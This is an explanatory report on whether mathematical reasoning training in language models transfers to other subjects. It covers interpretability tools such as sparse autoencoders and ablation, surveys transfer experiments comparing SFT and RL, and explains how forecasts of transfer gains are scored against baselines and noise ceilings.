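# Predicting from a model's internals whether a reasoning skill will transfer

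## What it means to predict the transfer of a reasoning skill from inside a model

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous corpus. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Much of it aims to improve reasoning, which means working through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers often use mathematics for this training because a program can check the final answer. Many also hope for transfer, an improvement that carries over to subjects the model has not practised. This sometimes happens, but the model can also get worse at those subjects. Developers usually find out by running the training and then testing the model.

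Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with written-out solutions. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with fourteen subject areas, its engineering score fell by 9.8 points, the largest drop of any subject, while its law score fell by only 0.19 points. Someone asked to predict these changes before the second test could reasonably have guessed that engineering would improve, because it is full of calculation, and that law would not.

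Whether a reasoning skill transfers from one subject to another depends on the model as well as the subjects. After training on the same 817 problems, Qwen lost 6.36 points in chemistry and Google's Gemma2-9B-Instruct lost 0.62. At least part of the explanation presumably lies inside the models. Interpretability research studies the computations within a network as well as its output. If researchers understood what mathematical training changes in a model, and what the model uses to answer an engineering question, they ought to be able to predict how the training will affect its engineering performance.

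### Training and transfer gain

In this report, the base model is the model before the reasoning training under study. Elsewhere, the term often means a model fresh from pretraining. The base model in the LIMO experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already gone through some post-training to make it follow instructions. The reasoning training can take two main forms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written solutions. The developer supplies problems *x* with solutions *y* and adjusts the model's parameters to lower −log p(*y* | *x*), which makes those solutions more probable. The LIMO training used SFT. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and the developer gives each attempt a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) and adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. In mathematics the reward mostly depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the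 model has no set solution to copy.

The choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) can matter as much as the training data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models on the same mathematical data with each method. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly on a mathematics test, with 69.2% after SFT and 71.4% after RL. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the base model scored 77.6%, the RL version 76.1% and the SFT version 30.1%.

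The subject of the training problems is the source domain, and a subject absent from them is a held-out domain. Transfer gain is the change in score on a held-out domain:

$$\text{transfer gain} = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$$

Transfer can be negative, as it was for engineering. Qwen's 6.6-point gain in mathematics doesn't count as transfer, because mathematics was the source domain. "Held-out" means held out only from the reasoning training, since the base model will have read plenty of law and engineering in pretraining. Scores also depend on the test used. After training on LIMO, Qwen's score fell by 2.89 points on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro but rose on the other mathematics test.

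### What there is to look at inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. These numbers, and the others that the network computes on the way to its output, are its activations. Each layer of the network contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. Both add their output to a running total:

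$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, *a* is what the attention module adds and *m* is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is convenient to measure because it includes everything that earlier layers have added.

Raw activations are hard to read because a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for something recognisable, such as an equation or a refusal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature more strictly, requiring its activity both to predict the presence of the concept and to affect what the model does about it. Researchers disagree about whether to prefer directions to single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse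 in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as learned directions do.

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt vector *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises

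$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, the sum penalizes using many or strong features, and λ sets their relative weight.

In a toy case, an activation has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0) for fractions, (0, 1) for dates and (0.6, 0.8) for equations. A strength of 3 on fractions and 4 on dates rebuilds *h* exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ. A strength of 5 on equations alone also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 5λ, so training pushes the encoder towards representing *h* as equations with strength 5. After training, a person or another model labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The SAE that Zhang and colleagues used on Qwen had 28,672 features and took the residual stream at layer 25 as input.

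The most compact description of a network may not be the one the network uses. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A general feature can also fail to activate where a narrower one covers the same case. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. This makes it harder to forecast transfer from features, since whether two domains appear to share a feature may depend on how the dictionary happened to turn out.

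A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once, with a shared set of features and a separate decoder for each model. Shi and colleagues used one to represent a base model, its SFT version and its RL version in the same feature space. The size of a feature's decoder weights in each model shows which of the three the feature mainly belongs to.

Features describe what a model represents at some point in its computation. A circuit describes how the model's parts work together on a task. It consists of the components and connections that are most important for the task according to an attribution method, which divides the credit for an output among the parts. The parts may be features or whole attention modules and MLPs.

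Researchers use ablation to check whether a part matters. They switch the part off by setting its activations to zero or to a neutral value, such as an average, and measure how much worse the model performs. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the part was needed for a quarter of the performance. That figure means little without a control, because almost any damage can hurt performance, so Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random parts of the same size. In the LIMO case, Zhang and colleagues found that mathematics accuracy fell quickly as they zeroed the features that training had shifted most, but the model kept strong mathematical ability when they zeroed random features.

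In-context learning changes no parameters. The experimenter puts a few solved problems in the prompt before a new one, and the model picks up the pattern from them. This is useful here as a preview of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues record the base model's features with and without two worked LIMO solutions in the prompt, and guess that the features that change most are the ones training would change.

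### Three moments for a prediction

Someone can make a statement about transfer gain before the training, between the training and the test, or after the test. The timing determines what information they have.

A forecast made before training uses the base model and the training data, since the trained model does not exist yet. It also requires a sample of the held-out domain, because a name such as "engineering" does not specify what the domain contains, but questions without answers are enough. For the simpler of their two proposed scores, Zhang and colleagues run held-out questions through the base model and add up the activity of the features selected using the LIMO preview.

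A before-evaluation forecast may also use the trained model, which shows what training changed, but not that model's scores on the held-out domain. Zhang and colleagues turned to this kind of forecast when they tried their method on RL. In-context learning poorly previewed which features RL would shift, and the resulting score correlated only weakly with the changes in performance. The correlation became strong when they used the features that RL had actually shifted, but a forecast made this way requires completing the RL run first.

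An after-the-fact explanation can also use the held-out scores. Shi and colleagues wanted to know which features carry the benefit of RL into other subjects. For each of five non-mathematical tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, then looked for features that were more active in the RL model on those questions. They kept the features that appeared in all five tests, which left 50 for one model and 16 for another. This procedure may well explain the transfer, but it could not have predicted it, because it starts by using the scores to select questions on which transfer has already happened.

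The second score that Zhang and colleagues propose, which gave steadier results across models, is a borderline case because it requires five solved examples from each held-out domain. The forecaster sees correct answers but no scores of the trained model. This still counts as a before-training forecast, because the examples don't reveal how the training will turn out. But they do show what good work in the domain looks like, so any rival method should get the same examples, and they should be left out of the test used to check the forecast. The base model's score on the held-out test is a similar case. It reveals *S*<sub>before</sub> but not the change, and a forecaster who uses it should say so.

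Timing alone does not determine whether a statement is a prediction or an after-the-fact explanation. If a formula's inventor chose its layer or number of features by checking which choice best fitted the held-out scores, the formula is partly an explanation, even if it is called a prediction. The usual guard against this is preregistration, which means recording a forecast before the result exists.

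### How a forecast tests an explanation

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output, such as the next token or a label. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from scientific prediction, which means using a theory to say what should happen under stated conditions, so that the theory can turn out wrong. They want interpretability claims to be predictive in that sense, as well as falsifiable and reproducible. They judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards, and they rate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a "maybe" for prediction.

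Interpretability researchers already make predictions, mostly about interventions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph of the features through which a model arrives at its output for a given prompt. The researchers change a feature's activation and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph implies. The responses generally matched the graph, with some deviations. This test can show that a graph is wrong, but the researchers choose the prompt, the feature and the change, and they test the graph on the same prompt that produced it.

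Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, propose also judging explanations of a model by whether they predict how the unmodified model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting transfer before training requires more, because the trained model does not exist yet. The forecaster has to predict both what the training will change and how that change will affect the model's behaviour in a different subject.

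Suppose a researcher believes that a certain group of features does the arithmetic in Qwen's answers. The researcher can test this by zeroing the group, and the belief may pass. A further test is to predict whether training on 817 mathematics problems will raise or lower the engineering score. The researcher hasn't seen that result, so they can't have adjusted the explanation to fit it. A failed prediction can show that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but not detailed enough.

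An internal quantity can correctly predict transfer without causing it, much as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Only an intervention on that quantity would show whether it causes transfer.

### What a forecast is good for

The most direct use of a transfer forecast is choosing training data. Zhang and colleagues added 220 examples from engineering and law to the LIMO set. Extra engineering examples improved engineering performance substantially, while extra law examples did little for law performance, which had barely declined. When they divided the 220 examples in proportion to their forecast scores for the two subjects, the trained model performed evenly on both. Mathematics accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.1% instead of 81.3%. A developer with a reliable forecast could divide the examples this way before the first training run.

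Developers can also use a forecast to decide what to test. No set of tests covers everything people will ask of a model, and Lee and colleagues see choosing tests as a main use of predictive interpretability. Evaluators would look inside the model for signs of the kinds of input on which it is likely to fail, then write tests for those. This is most of the value of a before-evaluation forecast, because running a trained model on a ready-made multiple-choice test costs little compared with training it. The forecast is therefore useful mainly where no test exists yet or where marking the answers takes an expert.

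### Two intuitive criteria

To predict from a model's internals whether skill in mathematics will carry over to engineering, one could look for features common to both domains, or zero those features and see whether performance in both suffers. Shi and colleagues use related checks in their account of RL, but only among the non-mathematical tests. They look for features common to those tests and then zero them, without including mathematics, the source domain, in either step.

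- **Same features.** The model uses the same features when it reasons in the source domain and when it reasons in the held-out domain. To check this, a researcher lists the features that matter most in each domain and measures how far the lists overlap.
- **Shared damage.** Removing those features hurts performance in both domains. To check this, a researcher ablates the features on the common list, tests the model in each domain, and compares the losses with those from ablating random features.

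Both checks can be run on the base model, so they might be used to forecast transfer before training. If the two domains share features, and removing those features hurts performance in both, then training in one should improve performance in the other.

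## How far reasoning gains carry over to other domains

Both checks assume that training in one domain helps another domain that relies on the same features. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Some report gains in almost every subject, while others report mostly losses. The results differ partly because the groups used different models and tests and averaged their scores differently.

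### The transferability index

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models with their base models on twelve tests, sorted into three groups. The mathematics group contains competition and textbook problems, including two years of AIME, an American contest with 30 problems a year. "Other reasoning" covers programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exams. "Non-reasoning" covers answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting made-up facts and common sense about time.

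For each group *g*, they took the change in score on each of its *n* tests, divided it by the score before training, and averaged the results:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{S_{\text{after},t} - S_{\text{before},t}}{S_{\text{before},t}}$$

Their transferability index divides this relative gain by the one in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means a group's relative gain was half the relative gain in mathematics. A negative index means the group got worse while mathematics improved.

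In Huan and colleagues' results, all nine SFT models have negative indices on the non-reasoning tests, and five of the six RL models have positive ones. The two methods are harder to distinguish on the other reasoning tests. Among models with 32 billion parameters, the RL model has an index of 15.8 and the three SFT models range from 13.4 to 16.8.

This comparison has a serious confound. All six RL models started from models fresh from pretraining, but seven of the nine SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions, so they had more of that ability to lose. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scores 47.4% fresh from pretraining and 80.0% in its instruction-trained version.

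### One experiment, run twice

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model, Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used only solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B that had correct final answers. For RL, they rewarded correct final answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later repeated most of this recipe in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using the same base model and problem collection. The scores below are percentages, with Huan and colleagues' results in the 2025 columns and Cheng and colleagues' in the 2026 columns.

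| Test | Base 2025 | SFT 2025 | RL 2025 | Base 2026 | SFT 2026 | RL 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
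| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

The RL model beat the SFT model on seven of the eight held-out tests in 2025 and on six in 2026. Changes on individual tests were less consistent. Counting both methods, the transfer gain had the same sign in both years in 12 of 16 cases. RL slightly raised the IFEval and HaluEval scores in 2025 but lowered them in 2026. SFT cut the MC-TACO score by 29.5 points in 2025 and raised it by 16.7 in 2026.

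The oddest difference is on ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other before either group trained it. The two groups must therefore have run or scored the test differently.

The low score also distorts the transferability index. The rise on ACPBench from 10.7% to 68.6% is a relative gain of 541%, which outweighs the other three tests in its group. Huan and colleagues report indices for other reasoning of 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL, but applying their formula to their scores gives about 86 and 84, so RL has no lead. Without ACPBench, the index is roughly zero for SFT and 15 for RL. A third model, which they trained by SFT on solutions without the long "thinking" part, has an index of 741.5, largely because its mathematics improved so little that the formula divides by a small number. Transfer gain in points on each test is a much better target for a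 forecast.

### Training on one domain at a time

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open RL models with their base models on 16 tests of mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. A few extreme models affect these averages, but the medians (+1.7 and −2.5) also show a gain in the training domains and a loss elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their training domains, so they had no gain to carry over.

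Those models differed in data and training settings, so Hu and colleagues also did three RL runs of their own. Each run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and used 40,000 problems from a single domain. The mathematics run gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 on everything else. None of the runs produced a statistically significant overall gain outside its own domain.

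The finding that mathematical RL harms knowledge-intensive reasoning rests mostly on one test. After the mathematics run, the score on FinBench, a finance test, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%, while the changes on the other four knowledge tests ranged from −2.8 to +2.0 points. All three runs lowered the FinBench score, including the one on knowledge questions. The mathematics run also raised the LiveCodeBench score from 17.5% to 20.3%.

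Hu and colleagues think that gains carry over between domains whose problems call for similar steps. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 test questions and GPT-4o label each step of the solutions, for example as planning, setting up, executing or checking. They then compared domains by their Jeffreys divergence, where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of step type *i* in the two domains:

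$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. This fits the finding that mathematics transfers better to code than to knowledge. But swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the divergence unchanged, whereas transfer depends on direction. Training on knowledge questions significantly improved mathematics, while training on mathematics lowered the knowledge scores. A symmetric measure, such as this divergence or a count of the features two domains share, can't predict that difference by itself.

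Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found much broader transfer in *REASONING GYM*. Their library generates and scores unlimited puzzles of more than 100 types. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on one category at a time, then tested the model on a held-out task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic, but only from 0% to 3.3% in games.

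Transfer to other categories was often larger. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. Even training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points. But scores on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, fell by about two points after training on either games or algebra. The base model's geometry score of 0.8% suggests that it may have struggled to present its answers as well as to solve the problems. The training gave a small extra reward for correct formatting. Better formatting could raise the reported scores, even though they count only correct answers, because a marking program can't credit an answer it can't find.

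*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tests models on scientific argument, a domain much further from mathematics. One task is to decide whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer accepts the criticism, disputes it or does neither. OpenAI's o3 got 49.5% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.5%, which is about chance, although both scored above 93% at finding claims in grant abstracts. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that strong general reasoning doesn't transfer to scientific argument. Their results can't show this because they have no scores for either model before its reasoning training, when o3, for example, could have scored 30% or 60%.

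They also trained small Llama models on argumentation, first with SFT and then with RL, and left one task, answering questions about papers, out of the RL stage. They report that performance on that task improved during RL anyway, but in their separate experiment on the one-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the model's answers and human ones fell from 19.6 to 19.4. The SFT stage also included the task, so it wasn't fully held out.

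### Why the results conflict

Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%. Scores of 2.3% and 0.0% after SFT mean that the model mostly failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Huan and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which their SFT model, asked for a resignation email, spent more than 3,000 tokens repeatedly going over the instructions.

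Published data allow a rough check of whether format explains the losses. Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA and MC-TACO by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. SFT did not lower Qwen's scores on these two tests. It lowered those of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by 4.9 and 9.1 points, much less than Gemma's fall on HaluEval, from 61.2% to zero. Format therefore seems to explain the largest losses, though it can't explain all of them.

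Answer format can inflate gains as well. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RL and saw its average on twelve general reasoning tests rise from 33.8% to 43.8%. Three of those tests account for about eight of the ten points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2%, about what guessing among ten options would give, to 45.7%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much about law and biology from mathematics problems, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

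The length of training also matters, especially for SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual pattern of better mathematics and mixed results elsewhere. Over eight passes, many of the other scores fell, then recovered and ended above where they began. LiveCodeBench went from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3% and HaluEval from 54.7% to 72.8%. Huan and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes, as did Cheng and colleagues.

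Better transfer also depended on good data and a capable model. Training on lower-quality solutions cut the same model's LiveCodeBench score to 20.4%, and smaller models gained little or got worse. Models became less resistant to harmful requests even when their reasoning improved.

Hou and colleagues point out that the usual comparison also gives SFT less data. Their RL run used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT used one correct solution. When they gave SFT about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of RL attempts, it transferred as well as RL. A mixture with 90% of its solutions from the RL model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B transferred even better. SFT can match RL, though in this case someone had to run RL first to produce the data. *DeReason* (2026) also reports that SFT overtakes RL on the same problems as the amount of data grows.

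None of this explains why the same RL training affects two models differently. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma on the mathematics problems they had used for Qwen. On eight of the fourteen held-out tests, one model's score rose and the other's fell. On ACPBench, Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3. On ToolUse, a test of using software tools, Qwen lost 8.2 points and Gemma gained 9.3. Model family may not be the cause, because Gemma had already gone through instruction training and Qwen had not.

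What a model learned before RL plausibly affects how far its reasoning gains carry over. Most of these studies use GRPO, an RL method that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested the role of earlier learning with arithmetic in an invented number system. They used SFT to teach a small model to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from its end, or both, then applied RL on harder problems. Models that knew both strategies learned when to use each and passed 95% accuracy, while those that knew only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

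Cheng and colleagues turn this idea into a simplified mathematical model of transfer. Let *M* be the strategies that work on a new question and *S* the strategies that training favours most for questions like it. If π₀ gives the base model's probabilities, the chance of picking a workable strategy after RL is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the base model chooses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and only B and C work in the new domain. It then chooses a strategy that works 50% of the time. If training leaves only A and B, that falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If training leaves only B and C, it rises to 100%. On this account, the overlap between two domains determines how strongly the training carries over, but not whether it helps, so training on either domain could hurt performance on the other even if they share many features.

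Overlap with pretraining data would also explain why mathematics improves so easily. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four domains it trained on, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that RL on ordinary chat prompts improves mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics does. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on their mathematical puzzles, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the MATH test, but Llama gained only 1.1. These results are consistent with some models already having mathematical skill that almost any training brings out. The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments varies the pretraining data.

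The two studies group domains differently. Hu and colleagues count code as outside mathematics but average it with law and medicine, while Huan and colleagues put medical exams in the same group as programming. Their results on individual tests are closer than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, RL on mathematics raised LiveCodeBench scores and changed scores on a medical exam by less than three points.

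### What can be predicted without looking inside

The best-supported rule is that, after a short run on mathematics, a model trained with RL will usually do better on a held-out test than one trained with SFT on another model's solutions. This holds for 26 of 28 combinations of model and test in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, RL doesn't necessarily raise the held-out score above its level before training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that RL does less damage than SFT but brings only limited gains outside mathematics. The rule weakens when SFT runs for longer or gets as much data as RL.

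The target domain also helps predict whether gains carry over. RL on mathematics tends to improve programming. It raised LiveCodeBench scores by 0.3 to 10.9 points in Huan and colleagues' run, Hu and colleagues' main run and both of Cheng and colleagues' models. Instruction-following and refusal of harmful requests are more likely to get worse. Both of Cheng and colleagues' RL models scored worse on IFEval and on two safety tests.

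A third rule is to expect a large gain wherever the base model scores near or below chance, because learning the answer format may be enough to produce one.

These rules largely fail to explain why Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight tests. The method, training problems and subject were the same for both models, so the first two rules give both the same forecast. Starting scores hardly help, since the lower-scoring model gained in only five of the eight cases. An internal analysis that could predict which model would gain on each of these tests would add information that the behavioural record doesn't provide.

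## How a forecast of transfer is scored and what it must beat

A researcher might claim to have predicted, from the internals of Qwen and Gemma, which of the two would gain on each of those tests. How impressive that is depends on exactly what the researcher predicted and how well someone could have predicted it without looking at the internals.

A forecaster can predict the sign of a transfer gain, its size in points, or only how several domains will rank from most helped to most harmed. A ranking is enough for choosing which subjects to test first. A developer deciding whether a training run is worth doing needs at least the signs and usually the sizes, since a 0.19-point loss in law and a 9.8-point loss in engineering have the same sign.

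### Sign, size and ranking

Weather forecasters often score sizes by skill, which compares a forecast's squared error with that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (b_i - g_i)^2}$$

Here *g* is the true transfer gain in domain *i*, *f* is the forecast and *b* is the baseline's guess. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as good as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill.

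Suppose the true changes in three held-out domains are +6, +1 and −4 points. Their mean is +1, so a baseline that always guesses +1 is off by 5, 0 and 5, for a total squared error of 50. The table compares three forecasts. The rank correlation is 1 when the forecast puts the domains in the right order and −1 when it reverses that order.

| Forecast | Squared error | Skill | Correct signs | Rank correlation |
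|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +2, −1 | 14 | 0.72 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| +6, +1, +4 | 64 | −0.28 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
| +12, +7, +2 | 108 | −1.16 | 2 of 3 | 1.0 |

The forecast of +6, +1 and +4 gets every magnitude right and only one sign wrong, but guessing +1 everywhere would have been better. Each number in the forecast of +12, +7 and +2 is six points too high. That forecast has a perfect ranking and a perfect Pearson correlation, but a developer who relied on it would miss the only loss.

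Nobody could know in advance that the mean would be +1, so a realistic baseline would predict either the average gain from earlier runs or no change. Predicting no change has a squared error of 53 here. Forecasts of sign also need a baseline. In Huan and colleagues' RL run on Qwen, all eight held-out scores rose, so predicting that every score would improve would have gotten every sign right.

Researchers who study transfer mostly report correlations. Zhang and colleagues give correlations between 0.60 and 0.90 for their SAE-based scores, which don't show how accurate a forecast in points would be. *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?* (2026), a robot-learning study, shows that predicting the ranking of gains differs from predicting their size. It uses each task's gain in two training runs to predict its gain in a third. In some of its twelve comparisons between training recipes,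 the rank correlation is positive whichever run is held out. But the predicted sizes don't consistently beat both the mean gain and a simple guess based on task difficulty in any comparison. Even repeats of the same experiment can predict the result poorly. In one comparison, the prediction had the right sign for only 8 of 36 effects.

### The noise ceiling

If transfer gains change from run to run, no forecast can match them perfectly, and a low correlation may come from noise in the gains rather than a bad forecast. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach. Neuroscientists also use noise ceilings, because a brain scanner records a different response each time a person sees or hears the same thing. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares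 several ways to estimate the ceiling.

The split-half method requires several training runs from one base model, all tested on the same items, which may be single problems or whole domains. The researcher assumes that each item's gain is the sum of a part shared by all runs and a part specific to the run. The researcher then divides the runs into two halves, averages each item's gain within each half, and correlates the two lists of averages. The split-half agreement *r* is the average of this correlation over every possible division.

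This figure is too low for the average over all the runs, because each half contains only half as many runs and is therefore noisier. Let *a* be the variance of the shared part across items and *b* the variance of the noise left in the full average. A half average has twice as much noise, 2*b*, so

$$r = \frac{a}{a + 2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a}{a + b} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

*R* is the reliability of the full average, the fraction of its variance that is not noise. The last step, from *r* to *R*, is the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of a longer test from that of a shorter one.

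The best imaginable predictor would know the shared part exactly. Its covariance with the full average is *a*, so its correlation is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a}\,\sqrt{a+b}} = \sqrt{R}$$

This limit is the noise ceiling. A real predictor whose correlation with the average is ρ explains ρ² of the variance in the average. Even a perfect predictor could explain only a fraction *R* of that variance, so the real predictor explains ρ²/*R* of the explainable variance.

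If the two halves correlate at *r* = 0.6, then *R* is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, and the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. In a real case from reasoning training, the best predictor had a correlation of 0.52 and the ceiling was 0.95. Squaring the ceiling gives an *R* of 0.90, and 0.52² divided by 0.90 is 0.30, so the predictor explained only about 30% of the variance that could be predicted.

The ceiling can change with the formula used and with noise in the forecast. The split-half version that Lage-Castellanos and colleagues describe uses *R* without taking the square root. That is the correlation to expect from a second, equally noisy set of runs, and a noise-free predictor can exceed it. An *R* of 0.90 would give a ceiling of 0.90 under this version and 0.95 with the square root. The forecast may also be noisy. Two measures can correlate at most at the square root of the product of their reliabilities,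 a general rule that *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task* applies to a psychology experiment. Retraining a sparse autoencoder often changes its features, so a score built on them might have a reliability of 0.8. With an *R* of 0.90, that would lower the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.85.

### Which problems a model will improve on

The figures 0.52 and 0.95 come from *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026). Duan compared eighteen models trained from two small base models, eight from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen were public RL models from many groups. Duan trained the other two by distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger model's token probabilities on the student's own attempts.

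The test pool had up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems, 268 of them from 2025 and 2026. Duan sampled each base model up to 256 times per problem and each trained model 64 times, then studied the problems that the base model could solve, but only in at most about 10% of attempts. The gain on a problem is the change in its pass rate, the share of attempts with a correct answer.

The Qwen model often stopped without giving a final answer, and RL corrected this formatting problem. Duan therefore dropped the problems on which more than a quarter of the model's attempts lacked an answer. This left 249 problems for Qwen; DeepSeek had 156. If the dropped problems are included, the part common to all runs accounts for 87% of the variance in a single Qwen run, up from 36%. A forecaster could then have scored very well just by predicting where the base model would fail to finish.

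The remaining gains are also highly repeatable, with a noise ceiling for independent runs of 0.89 on DeepSeek and 0.90 on Qwen. Part of this agreement is artificial, because the same measured base pass rate is subtracted to get every run's gain, so an error in that rate shifts all the gains together. When Duan used separate base samples for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

These ceilings apply to the average of several runs. In a single run, only 28% of the variance on DeepSeek and 36% on Qwen is shared with other runs. Sampling noise explains another 5% and 7%, and the rest is specific to the run. A developer usually wants a forecast for one particular run, so the forecaster would also need to use what is known about that run's data and method.

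Duan then correlated the average gains with signals available before training. Several of these signals measure the probability the base model assigns to a correct solution written by a larger model of the same family.

| Signal | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood of that solution's least expected token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
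| Tokens outside the base model's top 16 guesses | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined (linear model) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
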